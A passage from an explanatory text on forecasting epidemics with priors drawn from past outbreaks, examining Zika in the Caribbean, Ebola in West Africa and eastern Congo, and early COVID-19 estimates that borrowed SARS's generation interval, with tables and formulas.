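Doubling the spread between past outbreaks doubles the width of the prior. Tripling the number of outbreaks halves the width here, because three outbreaks are too few to show how much islands vary. Even with many more outbreaks, the prior would be no narrower than the real variation between islands, about 1.0 to 1.8 in the last example.

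With so few outbreaks, σ also needs a prior, which is easy to overlook. In the 2017 analysis, the prior on the spread of reporting rates had 95% of its probability between 0.6 and 2.1 on the log-odds scale. If the average reporting rate is 40%, a spread of 1 means that most islands fall between 9% and 83%. The prior therefore practically ruled out nearly identical reporting rates across islands before the model used any counts.

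### The three priors

Riou and colleagues compared a non-informative prior, the regional prior described above, and a local prior. For the local prior, they replaced the first two steps with draws from the chikungunya posterior for the same island, so the Zika forecast for Martinique used information from Martinique's chikungunya epidemic.

| Prior | R0 for Zika | Reporting rate for Zika |
|---|---|---|
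| Non-informative | Mean 5, standard deviation 5 | Flat from 0 to 100% |
| Regional | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 30% |
| Local, Guadeloupe | Close to 1.5 | Peak near 19% |
| Local, Martinique | Close to 1.3 | 20% to 40% |
| Local, Saint-Martin | 1.0 to 1.8 | 3% to 39% |

The non-informative prior on R0 is the same Gamma distribution as EpiEstim's default. The regional prior is wide, as expected with only three past outbreaks, even though the three islands had fairly similar values of R0.

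The weekly forecasts were scored on accuracy (the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual cases) and sharpness (the average width of the 95% prediction band). Two weeks after the start of high epidemic activity, the non-informative prior produced forecasts that were far too high on all three islands. The regional prior reduced the error, but only the local prior greatly improved both accuracy and sharpness. The priors usually ranked in this order in the early weeks, and the differences mattered less as data accumulated.

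The next table gives the averages for all forecasts made before the peak, with the range in brackets. The first, second and fourth rows are ratios to the true value, so 1 is perfect.

| Forecast | Non-informative | Regional | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final number of reported cases | 3.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.7 (0.4 to 3.3) | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.5) |
| Upper bound on cases in the worst week | 15.3 (2.0 to 63.1) | 7.5 (3.0 to 25.5) | 2.4 (1.3 to 3.9) |
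| Date of the peak, months too late | 1.0 (−3.4 to 3.9) | 0.7 (−2.1 to 2.8) | 0.9 (−1.1 to 3.2) |
| Length of high epidemic activity | 1.3 (0.1 to 2.6) | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.7) |

A hospital would use the upper bound on the worst week to plan its capacity. With the non-informative prior, it would on average have prepared for 15 times the actual peak. The average of 1.1 for final size makes the individual forecasts look better than they were, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. At least one forecast was only 0.4 times the true size. Past epidemics helped much less with timing. The local prior barely changed the average error in the peak date, though it narrowed the range.

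### Martinique in February 2016

Martinique's epidemic started early and suddenly, and produced 37,400 reported cases in a population of about 385,000. Riou and colleagues give forecasts of that total made in two consecutive weeks.

| Date and prior | Forecast of total cases | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, non-informative | 105,000 | 5,300 to 340,000 |
| 14 February, non-informative | 8,100 | 5,700 to 13,700 |
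| 7 February, local | 47,200 | 20,900 to 71,100 |

On 7 February, the forecast with non-informative priors was nearly three times too high, but its interval was 335,000 cases wide, which made the uncertainty obvious. The upper limit implied that 88% of the population would be reported as sick. A week later, the interval had narrowed to 8,000 cases, and the true total was almost three times its upper limit. The interval with local priors was about 50,000 cases wide and contained the true total.

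These numbers follow from the model's equations. R0 determines the share z of the population infected by the end of an epidemic, through the equation z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). For an R0 of 1.3, z is 42%, or about 163,000 people in Martinique. Multiplying that total by the reporting rate gives the number of reported cases, which is 41,000 at a rate of 25% and 81,000 at 50%, the average of the flat prior.

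Early case counts provide little information about the reporting rate, because it affects the model only through the number of people still susceptible. After 1,000 reported cases in Martinique, 99% of the population is still susceptible if the reporting rate is 25%, and 95% if it is 5%. The expected count for the following week differs by only 4%, which is too little to detect in noisy data, but the final count is five times as high with the 25% rate as with the 5% rate.

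This probably also explains the sudden drop on 14 February. R0 is constant in the model, so growth can slow only by chance or because susceptible people are running out. A fit with a flat prior can explain a low weekly count by a shortage of susceptible people, which requires a huge number of unreported infections. With an R0 of 1.3, a final total of 8,100 cases means a reporting rate of 5%, a value to which Martinique's local prior gave almost no probability.

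The method worked here largely because the prior was accurate. Without any Zika data, an R0 of 1.3 and a reporting rate between 20% and 40% imply 33,000 to 65,000 reported cases, which is close to the local forecast for 7 February.

The fits to the complete epidemics confirm that the prior on the reporting rate mattered most. All three priors soon gave similar estimates of R0. But in Martinique and Saint-Martin, the non-informative prior still gave a credible interval of roughly 20% to 80% for the reporting rate at the end of the epidemic. The reporting-rate estimates converged only in Guadeloupe, after its sharp peak. In a sensitivity test, an informative prior on the reporting rate alone did about as well as informative priors on both quantities. Fintzi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated outbreak, but they centred their informative prior near a true value they had chosen,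 whereas the Zika prior came from real epidemics.

### The condition: exchangeability

The hierarchical method assumes that the new outbreak and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the forecaster's probabilities. For example, if the forecaster knows only that three islands have R0 values of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, every assignment of these values to the islands must be equally probable.

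A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects this condition to the model. If a forecaster would regard any number of such outbreaks as exchangeable, the forecaster's probabilities are the same as if each outbreak were an independent draw from a common distribution that the forecaster doesn't know exactly. The hierarchical model estimates this distribution. The outbreaks don't have to be alike, since σ allows for differences. But if the forecaster has information that sets the new outbreak apart, the model must include it.

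Zika and chikungunya outbreaks are not exchangeable without adjustment, because doctors see a smaller share of Zika infections. Riou and colleagues used the Polynesian ratios to make this adjustment. They also tried using the Caribbean chikungunya estimates unadjusted and using the Polynesian Zika estimates directly, but both gave poor forecasts overall. The 2017 estimates suggest this was because unadjusted chikungunya data would roughly double the reporting rate, and because R0 was higher in French Polynesia than in the Caribbean, especially Martinique.

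*Real-time assessment of Health-Care Requirements during the Zika virus epidemic in Martinique* (Andronico and colleagues, 2017) provides real-time evidence on the second shortcut. A few weeks into the epidemic, the team predicted far fewer cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome than a simple extrapolation from French Polynesia implied, and correctly forecast that eight intensive care beds and seven ventilators would be enough. But according to Riou and colleagues, the team also found that a prior from French Polynesia made its earliest predictions inaccurate.

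The adjustment assumes that the ratio between the two diseases is similar in Polynesia and the Caribbean. Yu, Huo and colleagues (2026) cast some doubt on this in *Identifying Key Factors in Predicting Chikungunya and Zika Transmission Across French Polynesia*. They refitted the outbreaks in the same nine territories with a model that includes mosquito numbers, temperature and rainfall. R0 ranged from 1.49 to 2.44 for Zika and from 1.15 to 4.84 for chikungunya, with the highest chikungunya values all in Polynesia. If these estimates are right, a Polynesian ratio would underestimate Zika's R0 in the Caribbean. However, when Riou and colleagues let the two diseases vary independently on each island in their 2017 analysis, the model's predictive score did not improve. A few weeks of Zika counts were enough to correct R0, so this disagreement matters less for the forecasts than an error in the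 reporting ratio, which would have lasted much longer.

A forecaster has to judge exchangeability before knowing the outcome, and a plausible judgement can be wrong, as happened with Ebola in West Africa and eastern Congo. Riou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about when information carries over between diseases and places. They cite an encouraging correlation of 0.62 between the reproduction numbers of the 1889 and 1918 influenza pandemics in the same US cities. That is substantial for pandemics almost three decades apart, but it leaves more than half of the variation between cities unexplained.

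### How far the result carries

The Zika test was retrospective, because the researchers chose the model and the priors after the outcome was known. A forecaster could still have built these priors in time, since all the past data existed before the epidemic began. The averages cover many weekly forecasts, but these come from only three epidemics on neighbouring islands, and successive forecasts for one island share most of their data.

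A cruder calculation shows that much of the success came from the choice of past epidemics. French Polynesia reported 0.44 Zika cases for every chikungunya case. Multiplying each Caribbean island's chikungunya count by 0.44 gives 32,000 Zika cases for Martinique and 35,000 for Guadeloupe, both within about 15% of the actual totals. For Saint-Martin it gives fewer than half the actual number, although the chikungunya count there covers only the first wave. This calculation provides no uncertainty interval, and the ratio varied from 0.21 to 0.91 across the six Polynesian territories, which for Martinique means anything from 15,000 to 66,000 cases. The hierarchical model accounts for that variation and can update the forecast as Zika cases are reported.

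Local priors also require a recent outbreak of a similar disease in the same place. Where there hasn't been one, the regional prior's results are a more realistic guide to how well the method can perform, and its forecasts of final size were still 1.7 times too high on average. Mainland France had no comparable history before its 2025 chikungunya outbreak. In *A real-time mechanistic framework for early inference of chikungunya transmission*, Tegar, Brass and colleagues (2026) relied instead on a model of how climate affects mosquitoes and transmission.

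The same disease can behave differently when it returns to an island. Chikungunya returned to La Réunion in 2024, almost twenty years after a large epidemic. In *Modeling Outbreak Prediction and the Impact of Emergency Vaccination*, Boer, Vondeling and colleagues (2025) used the earlier epidemic to set remaining immunity at 20% and to choose the month in which the outbreak would end. They placed the peak in mid-May on expert advice. With data up to February 2025, they projected that up to 27.5% of the population would be infected without vaccination. Santé publique France's *Résultats de l’enquête de séroprévalence du chikungunya à La Réunion, 2025* (2025) estimated that share at about 46%, based on an antibody survey. The epidemic also peaked earlier than forecast, between late March and late April, according to *Genomic insights into the re-emergence of chikungunya virus on Réunion Island*.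 The immunity figure probably didn't cause the error, since the survey report uses the same one. The forecast also assumed that mosquito control would become more effective, so the error can't be attributed only to the assumptions taken from the earlier epidemic.

### Borrowing from the same virus elsewhere

Before the Caribbean epidemics, the obvious source for a Zika prior was data from outbreaks in the Pacific. Champagne and colleagues (2016), in *Structure in the variability of the basic reproductive number (R0)*, estimated R0 for outbreaks on Yap, Tahiti, Moorea and New Caledonia. Their intervals for R0 run from 1.5 to 4.1, with generally higher and less certain values on smaller islands. By the final-size equation, 58% of the population becomes infected at an R0 of 1.5, and 98% at 4.1. For Martinique, whose local prior centred on 1.3, this range would have been too high and too wide.

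Some of the variation comes from the models rather than the islands. Champagne and colleagues fitted two models to each outbreak, and the one with explicit mosquitoes always gave the higher R0. The posteriors for the durations of incubation and infectiousness closely resembled the priors, so the estimates of R0 depended partly on the researchers' assumptions. In New Caledonia, which had no antibody survey, the model could not separate the reporting rate from the share of the population involved in the epidemic.

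Published R0 values can also differ because researchers define R0 differently. Kucharski, Funk and colleagues (2016), in *Transmission Dynamics of Zika Virus in Island Populations*, reported values between 2.6 and 4.8 for French Polynesia. Zika passes from person to mosquito to person, and some researchers count R0 for each of these two steps rather than for the full cycle. Champagne and colleagues therefore had to take the square roots of the published values before comparing them with their own, which reduced 4.8 to 2.2. A forecaster who put 4.8 into a model that used the per-step definition would have expected a much more explosive epidemic. Riou and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating R0 for every past outbreak with the same model they used for forecasting.

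### Other ways to borrow

Machine learning can use data from past epidemics without an explicit prior. *Transfer learning* trains a model on a problem with plenty of data, then reuses it, with or without adjustment, on a related problem with little. *Forecasting new diseases in low-data settings using transfer learning* (2022) used dengue to forecast Zika and influenza to forecast COVID-19 in Brazilian cities. A model trained only on dengue data forecast Zika up to five weeks ahead nearly as well as one also trained on early Zika data. In some COVID-19 forecasts, an influenza model adjusted with early COVID-19 data was more accurate than models trained on other cities' COVID-19 data from the whole period.

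In the same study's simulations, borrowing helped most when the two diseases had similar transmission and recovery rates. When the rates were far apart, models trained on the new disease itself did better. This agrees with the Zika results, but the method has no counterpart to σ, which represents how different the new disease might be. The algorithm that produced the best Zika forecasts gives less weight to past examples that don't resemble the new data, so it needs some new data for the comparison.

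Cook, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian forecasting of disease spread with little or no local data*, went further and made a forecast almost entirely from a prior. Chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease of deer, appeared in a new part of Michigan in 2017. They took a model of its spread in Wisconsin, fitted to 14 years of monitoring data, and used its posteriors for the rates of growth and diffusion as priors for Michigan. They used the 45 infected deer found in Michigan in 2017 only to suggest where the disease had entered. The forecast was therefore a prior predictive distribution, because they did not fit the model to local data.

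They used the 117 infected deer found in the study area over the next two years to compare it with the state's usual rule, which draws a 16 km circle around every known case.

| Area marked as affected | Size in km² | Later cases inside |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk 5% of the forecast map | 1,570 | 101 of 117 |
| State's 16 km rule | 5,300 | 109 of 117 |
| Highest-risk 25% of the forecast map | 7,870 | 112 of 117 |

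The smallest forecast area contained 86% of the later cases and was less than a third the size of the area the rule covered. This is a good result for a forecast built on another state's data, and it supports borrowing such data when the host species and landscape are similar.

The width of the Michigan prior reflects how precisely researchers had estimated the rates in Wisconsin, so more years of monitoring there would make it narrower, even if Michigan were quite different. Data from one past outbreak cannot show how much outbreaks differ, a weakness the hierarchical prior for Zika was designed to avoid. Cook and colleagues suggest pooling estimates from several areas so that the prior includes this variation.

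## Ebola in West Africa and eastern Congo, 2014 to 2020: priors from past epidemics that misled

Borrowing from past epidemics worked for Zika because chikungunya had behaved similarly on the same islands. Earlier Ebola outbreaks were a poor guide to the size of the West African epidemic, even though they involved the same virus. Ebola causes severe, often fatal illness and spreads through the body fluids of the sick and the dead, so people often catch it while nursing a relative or preparing a burial. Every outbreak before 2013 had ended after a few hundred cases at most. *Ebola outbreak in DRC and Uganda; an East African public health concern* reports 28,652 cases in the West African epidemic between late 2013 and 2016. That was 67 times as many as in the largest earlier outbreak.

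### What the record implied in early 2014

*What do we really fear?* lists 19 outbreaks from 1976 to 2012, leaving out isolated cases. They ranged from 12 to 425 cases, with a median of 60 and a total of 2,403.

*Epidemiological dynamics of Ebola outbreaks* (House, 2014) fitted a Bayesian model to the sizes of all 24 completed outbreaks on the World Health Organization's list. In the model, an outbreak begins with an average of about 11 cases, infected by animals or before control measures start, and then spreads from person to person with a constant R. House estimated R at 0.88, with a 95% credible interval from 0.64 to 0.96. At that value, the average outbreak size is about 11/(1 − 0.88), or just over 90 cases.

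The next table shows how probable an epidemic as large as West Africa's would have been under several priors. The first three rows come from fitting standard curves to the 19 sizes. The others use House's formula for outbreak size, with the initial number of cases held at House's estimate.

| Prior on the size of a new outbreak | Chance of at least 28,652 cases |
|---|---|
| Log-normal curve, best fit | 1 in 65 million |
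| Log-normal curve, allowing for uncertainty about its mean and spread | 1 in 50,000 |
| Power law | 1 in 70 |
| House's model, R = 0.96 | 1 in 70 million |
| House's model, R = 0.99 | 1 in 170 |
| House's model, R = 1 | 1 in 27 |

Under a power law, the chance that an outbreak exceeds x cases is proportional to x^(−α), which falls much more slowly than the tail of a log-normal curve. The power law fits the record less well, since it implies that two or three of the 19 outbreaks should have exceeded 425 cases and none did. But 19 outbreaks are too few to rule it out firmly, and the two curves differ by a factor of about a million in the chance they give to a very large outbreak, which was the estimate that mattered most in 2014.

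House's interval for R excludes 1, but it mostly describes a typical outbreak, because the model gives every outbreak the same R. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how often an outbreak has an R near or above 1, and a couple of dozen outbreaks are too few to show that. If a forecaster starts with a flat prior on the share of outbreaks that escape control, then after 24 that did not escape, the expected share is still 1 in 26, and there is a 5% probability that the true share is above 11%. The record also contains no information about how large an escaped outbreak would become.

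House refitted the model with one hypothetical outbreak of 1,000 to 5,000 cases added. The estimate of R rose to 0.94 (0.87 to 0.99), and the estimated chance that an outbreak would have 1,000 to 5,000 cases was 2.3% (0.15% to 8.8%). House warned that a constant R so close to 1 is hard to interpret, and said that a model in which R changes with the public health response would be better.

### Why outbreak sizes have heavy tails

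Cases multiply during an epidemic, so small differences in the growth rate or in the time until control lead to large differences in the size of the outbreak. If Uganda's outbreak of 425 cases in 2000 had doubled every 20 days for another four months, it would have reached 27,200 cases.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its size has a very heavy one. Suppose an outbreak starts with L cases and grows at a rate r for a time t, so that its size is L × e^(rt). If r follows an exponential distribution with rate b, extreme growth rates are very rare. The chance that the outbreak exceeds x cases is the chance that r exceeds ln(x/L)/t, which is

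e^(−b × ln(x/L)/t) = (x/L)^(−b/t).

This is a power law with exponent b/t. The longer an epidemic grows without control, the smaller the exponent and the heavier the tail. If b/t is 1 or less, the average size is infinite. No real epidemic can exceed the population, but the result shows why an average of past sizes is a poor guide.

More data would only slowly clarify the shape of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied death tolls from 72 major epidemics over the past 2,500 years and concluded that they are extremely fat-tailed. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) re-examined the same epidemics and found that a log-normal tail explains the death tolls equally well or better. Two dozen Ebola outbreaks are too few to determine the tail's shape when 72 major epidemics are not enough. A prior on outbreak size should therefore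 have a heavier tail than the best-fitting curve.

By 1 July 2014, 100 days after the first report, West Africa had 759 confirmed, probable and suspected cases, according to *Notes from the Field*. The outbreak was already larger than any before it, so forecasters had good reason to stop treating it as a sample from the same distribution as past outbreaks.

### The projection of 1.4 million cases

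In September 2014, a CDC team made the opposite error. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting. The first figure is 19 times the total cases reported in all affected countries over the entire epidemic.

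Their model, a spreadsheet called EbolaResponse, used an average incubation period of 6.3 days and an infectious period of six days, both taken from past outbreaks. It divided patients into those in hospital, those at home with precautions against transmission, and those at home without. The team adjusted the share of patients in each group, their daily risk of infecting others and the number of imported cases until the curve looked close to the reported cases. They then held these values constant and ran the model forward.

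EbolaResponse held transmission constant, which amounts to a zero-width prior, although the model is not Bayesian. This does little harm over a short period. The model's estimates were within 9% of the counts in both countries 11 to 16 days after its last data. But 20 January was 145 days after the last data. Reported cases were doubling about every 20 days, so there was time for roughly seven doublings, and the effect of any slowdown would compound over all of them. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

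The correction for underreporting was another weak point. The team used the model to predict how many hospital beds Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August, and compared this with experts' estimates of the beds actually in use. The estimates were about 2.5 times the prediction, so the team multiplied all cases by 2.5. However, they could not tell from one day's bed count whether cases were underreported or patients were more likely to go to hospital, or stayed longer, than the model assumed. The team also acknowledged that the factor could change over time and differ between regions.

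CDC defended the projection as a conditional scenario. The original paper states the condition clearly and adds that the higher numbers become "very unlikely" once control measures expand. CDC's *Questions and Answers* called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, later described the estimates as a worst case that the international community had acted to prevent. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. CDC's model had also predicted that the epidemic would decline once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission, with safe burials where needed.

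This is a fair defence of the paper, since an outcome can't refute a scenario whose condition was never met. But a health authority deciding how much to prepare also needs the condition's probability, which the paper didn't give. There was already some evidence against constant transmission. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, published on 2 September, found that R might have dropped to around 1 in Guinea by the end of May and in Sierra Leone by the end of July, though not in Liberia by the end of August. The epidemic grew fastest in Liberia, but *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that R there fell well below 1 after mid-October. The gap between the scenario and the outcome can't all be attributed to aid, because the scenario also excluded changes in community behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials.

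### Eastern Congo: control that did not arrive on schedule

On 1 August 2018, the World Health Organization announced an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which later spread to neighbouring Ituri. The country had ended nine earlier outbreaks, and responders now had an effective vaccine. Worden, Wannier and colleagues (2019), in *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*, forecast its course partly from past outbreaks. Their main method had four steps:

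1. Estimate R for each day of 14 past outbreaks, and fit a declining curve to each, R = R_initial × e^(−τd), where d is the day of the outbreak and τ is the rate of decline.
2. Turn the 14 pairs of R_initial and τ into a continuous distribution, which serves as the prior.
3. Draw pairs from it and simulate outbreaks, with random variation in how many people each case infects and an average of 14.5 days between successive cases.
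4. Keep the simulations that roughly match the reported counts so far, and run them until they end.

The fourth step acts as the likelihood, because it discards parameter values that fail to reproduce the data. But R declines steadily in every remaining simulation, because the prior contained no outbreak in which control improved and then collapsed. With an R_initial of 2 and a decline of 1% a day, for example, R falls below 1 after 69 days and to 0.1 by day 300.

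The choice of reference class, the set of past outbreaks that a forecaster treats as comparable, made the prior more optimistic. Worden and colleagues excluded the first outbreak in each country, reasoning that health services and communities respond differently once they have experience. The record supports this, since the median size in the list of 19 outbreaks is 284 cases for the first outbreak in a country and 48 for later ones. However, the rule also removed the West African epidemic, the only example of an outbreak that had escaped control for a long time.

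By 25 February 2019, 875 cases had been reported. The table shows projections of the outbreak's final size from that date. It also includes forecasts for a different outbreak, in Équateur province in western Congo. *Projections of Ebola outbreak size and duration with and without vaccine use* (Kelly, Worden and colleagues, 2019) made those forecasts with nearly the same method, using data up to 27 May 2018.

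| Outbreak and method | Cases so far | Median projection | Published 95% interval | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Kivu and Ituri, simulation | 875 | 990 | 860 to 1,295 | 3,478 |
| North Kivu and Ituri, regression on past outbreaks | 875 | 953 | 882 to 1,136 | 3,478 |
| North Kivu and Ituri, Gott's rule | 875 | 1,749 | 921 to 17,498 | 3,478 |
| Équateur, simulation with high vaccine coverage | 48 | 82 | 55 to 156 | 54 |
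| Équateur, simulation with low vaccine coverage | 48 | 104 | 58 to 271 | 54 |
| Équateur, simulation without vaccination | 48 | 213 | 64 to 1,450 | 54 |

Within seven weeks, the count in North Kivu and Ituri passed the upper limits of both forecasts based on past outbreaks, reaching 1,312 on 14 April. In Équateur, the simulations overestimated an outbreak that was nearly over. The prior erred in opposite directions for two outbreaks that began within weeks of each other in the same country. It reflected the average speed of control in past outbreaks, but the response was faster than that in Équateur and far slower in North Kivu and Ituri.

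By October 2018, transmission in eastern Congo had moved into areas of active fighting, and the World Health Organization reported that responders were not tracing up to 80% of contacts. *Real-time predictions of the 2018–2019 Ebola virus disease outbreak* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 100 armed groups in the region and attacks on treatment centres. Some communities resisted the control efforts. In a note added in June 2019, Worden and colleagues wrote that their model appeared to overestimate how quickly transmission was slowing, and that the assumptions behind their choice of past outbreaks "must be called into question".

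The model's fit had started to worsen earlier. In August 2018, the team kept only simulations that came within 4 cases of the reported counts, or 4% of the total at the time. By February, too few simulations came that close, so the team had to accept differences of up to 150 cases, or 17%.

The wrong assumption also distorted the estimate of vaccine coverage. The team compared three levels of coverage by counting how many simulations at each level passed the filter. By February, no simulations with high coverage passed, and zero coverage seemed the most likely. But if the model exaggerated the natural decline in transmission, it could match the rising case counts only by underestimating vaccine coverage. Worden and colleagues later acknowledged that their coverage estimates might be too low for this reason.

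### A forecast that admits ignorance

Gott's rule, the third method in the table, uses no past outbreaks. It puts a flat prior on the share of the epidemic that has already happened. If that share is α and there have been Y₀ cases so far, the final size is Y₀/α. The final size exceeds y whenever α is below Y₀/y, so

P(final size > y) = Y₀/y.

The median is therefore twice the current count. With 875 cases, the rule assigns a probability of 875/3,478, or 25%, to an epidemic at least as large as the real one, while both other methods gave it a probability near zero. The published interval is a little too narrow, because it runs from 875/0.95 to 875/0.05 and so contains 90% of the probability. A 95% interval would extend to 35,000 cases.

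Worden and colleagues concluded that broad estimates of this kind may be valuable in epidemics. The rule is a useful check on a confident forecast, but a planner can do little with a range from 900 to 17,500 cases. It also doesn't account for how fast cases are rising, so an outbreak with 50 cases and no new ones for a month gets the same forecast as one with 50 cases that is doubling every week.

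A more practical way to avoid misleading precedents is to use only data from the current outbreak and forecast only a few weeks ahead, as Kelly, Park and colleagues did. Their model, a Hawkes process, adds a background rate of new cases to a contribution from each recent case, and estimates from the data how quickly that contribution fades. From 14 April 2019, it projected 1,892 cases nine weeks later, with a 95% interval of 1,525 to 2,641. The actual count was 2,136. The intervals for the six-week and three-week forecasts also contained the actual count. The model can't predict a sudden change in transmission, which is one reason to keep its forecasts short.

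### How quickly forecasts became unreliable

The best evidence on how far ahead an Ebola forecast could be trusted comes from Western Area, Sierra Leone, which includes the capital. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) evaluated weekly forecasts based on model fits they had made during the West African epidemic. Their model let transmission drift randomly from day to day, so recent data could quickly correct its estimates. They fixed the incubation period at 9.4 days and used a flat prior from 1 to 5 for the initial R0.

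To test calibration, they found where each actual count ranked among the predictions made for it. If the stated probabilities are right, 10% of counts should fall in the lowest tenth of the predictions, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. They then tested whether the ranks were spread evenly. A p-value of 0.1 or more meant no evidence of poor calibration, and 0.01 or less meant good evidence of it. The results below are for the best-calibrated of 16 versions of the model. The last column, which should be 50%, follows from their measure of bias.

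| Weeks ahead | Calibration test (p-value) | Average probability placed above the actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 65% |
| 4 | below 0.01 | 70% |

Calibration was acceptable up to two weeks ahead and poor by four. These results overstate the forecasts' performance, because the team identified the best version afterwards. The version it published during the epidemic was poorly calibrated at every horizon. Each test also used fewer than 25 forecasts, so a high p-value is only weak evidence that the forecasts were reliable.

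The forecasts increasingly overestimated cases because R was falling. The median estimate of R for Western Area dropped from 2.9 in August 2014 to 1.3 in early November and 0.3 by early February. The best version of the model held transmission constant from the last data point. Meltzer and colleagues made the same assumption, but Funk and colleagues limited the error by refitting their model every week and publishing forecasts no more than three weeks ahead. Letting transmission keep drifting at random did not help, because random drift has no downward trend. At three weeks, a simple statistical model with no epidemiology in it had a smaller average error than the Funk model, 73 cases a week against 93.

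A prior that favored a falling R, like the one Worden and colleagues built, would probably have improved these forecasts, but the same prior made forecasts worse in North Kivu. Forecasters could not have known in advance whether R would fall, so a sensible prior would have included both possibilities.

### What carried over from earlier outbreaks

The size of past outbreaks was a poor guide, but much of what researchers had learned about the virus remained true. *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* (Van Kerkhove, Bento and colleagues, 2015) collected published estimates for the Zaire species, which caused the West African epidemic.

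| Quantity | Range of estimates for the Zaire species | West Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Average incubation period | 5.3 to 12.7 days | 9 to 12 days |
| Average serial interval | 10 to 16.1 days | 14 to 15 days |
| Case fatality ratio | 69% to 88% | About 70% |
| R0 | 1.4 to 4.7 | Mostly 1.2 to 2.5 |

Past outbreaks were a better guide to Ebola's severity than the early data. In mid-August 2014, the crude case fatality ratio in West Africa was 54%, which was too low because the case count included patients who were still ill and would later die. A prior from past outbreaks would have raised the estimate toward the true value.

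In West Africa, R0 was similar to that of earlier Ebola outbreaks, but R stayed above 1 for much longer. How long R stays above 1 depends on how soon health workers detect the outbreak, how many patients they can isolate and whether communities trust them. These factors vary with the place and the response, so they can differ completely between outbreaks of the same virus.

The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. Suppose cases double every 20 days and patients are infectious for 5.6 days. In a standard model with an incubation stage, an average incubation period of 5.3 days implies an R0 of 1.41, and one of 9.4 days implies 1.58. The forecast of next week's cases is almost the same in both cases. By contrast, Meltzer and colleagues calculated that starting the expansion of treatment units on 23 October instead of 23 September would raise the peak from 1,335 cases a day to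 4,178.

For its Ebola scenarios in the Asia-Pacific region, *Model-Informed Risk Assessment and Decision Making for an Emerging Infectious Disease* uses values from the literature for the course of the disease and broad ranges for everything that depended on the response. Dividing a prior this way is reasonable when the virus is well known. But for Bundibugyo virus, a related species that caused a large epidemic in 2026, even knowledge of the biology came from only two earlier outbreaks.

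## COVID-19 in January 2020: borrowing the generation interval from SARS

When a new coronavirus began to spread in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019, forecasters had no earlier outbreaks of it to learn from. The nearest precedent was SARS, which a related coronavirus had caused in 2003. Forecasters could estimate the new outbreak's growth rate from case counts, but they also needed the generation interval to convert that rate into an R0. Contact tracers had established who infected whom for only a handful of patients, so many forecasters took the interval from SARS.

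### From growth rate to R0

If cases double every five days, each person may be infecting two others five days later or four others ten days later, since both produce the same case counts. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains that the growth rate r can be estimated from the counts alone, while R also requires an assumed generation interval.

The formula that connects r and R0 follows from the renewal model, in which today's infections equal R0 times a weighted sum of past infections. If infections grow steadily at rate r, the number τ days ago was e^(−rτ) times today's number. Dividing both sides by today's number gives

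1 = R0 × (average of e^(−rτ) over the generation interval).

Suppose the generation interval follows a Gamma distribution with mean G, and let k be its squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. The average is then (1 + k r G)^(−1/k), so

R0 = (1 + k r G)^(1/k).

With k = 1, the formula gives 1 + rG, as in the SIR model. As k approaches 0, the time between infections approaches exactly G days for everyone, and the formula approaches e^(rG). For a given mean, more variation in the interval implies a lower R0, because the early infections speed up growth.

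If r = 0.15 per day (cases double every 4.6 days) and k = 0.3, a SARS-like mean generation interval of 8.4 days gives an R0 of about 2.9, and a mean of 5 days gives about 2.0. The simple herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is the share of people who must be immune before the average case infects fewer than one other person, assuming everyone is equally likely to catch and spread the disease. It is 66% for the longer interval and 49% for the shorter.

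As in the earlier SIR example, the two values of G give the same forecast for next week but predict different effects from control measures. Halving transmission would leave infections doubling every 15 days if G is 8.4 days, but would just about stop growth if G is 5 days.

### Six pairs of patients and a prior from SARS

On 29 January 2020, Li, Guan and colleagues (2020) published *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia*, an analysis of the city's first 425 confirmed cases. They estimated the growth rate only from people who fell ill by 4 January, because they expected doctors to find a larger share of infections after the authorities announced the outbreak on 31 December. Their estimate was 0.10 per day (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16).

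For the serial interval, they had six pairs of patients, with gaps of 3, 5, 7, 7, 7 and 9 days. They combined these with an informative prior based on SARS, with a mean of 8.4 days and a standard deviation of 3.8. They estimated a mean serial interval of 7.5 days (5.3 to 19) and an R0 of 2.2 (1.4 to 3.9).

The six observed gaps average 6.3 days, so the estimate of 7.5 days lies between the data and the SARS mean of 8.4 days. If the estimate were a simple weighted average, the prior would have had the weight of seven or eight pairs, slightly more than the six observed. The prior's effect on R0 was modest. With a growth rate of 0.10 and k = 0.2, roughly the value for SARS, the formula gives an R0 of 1.8 for a mean of 6.3 days and 2.2 for 8.4 days. Uncertainty about the growth rate mattered more. With the mean held at 7.5 days, varying r across its interval gives an R0 from 1.4 to 2.9.

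The choice of SARS as the precedent had a larger effect. MERS, another coronavirus disease, has a published mean serial interval of 14.6 days. Putting that into the formula would have given an R0 of 3.6.

### Shorter estimates within weeks

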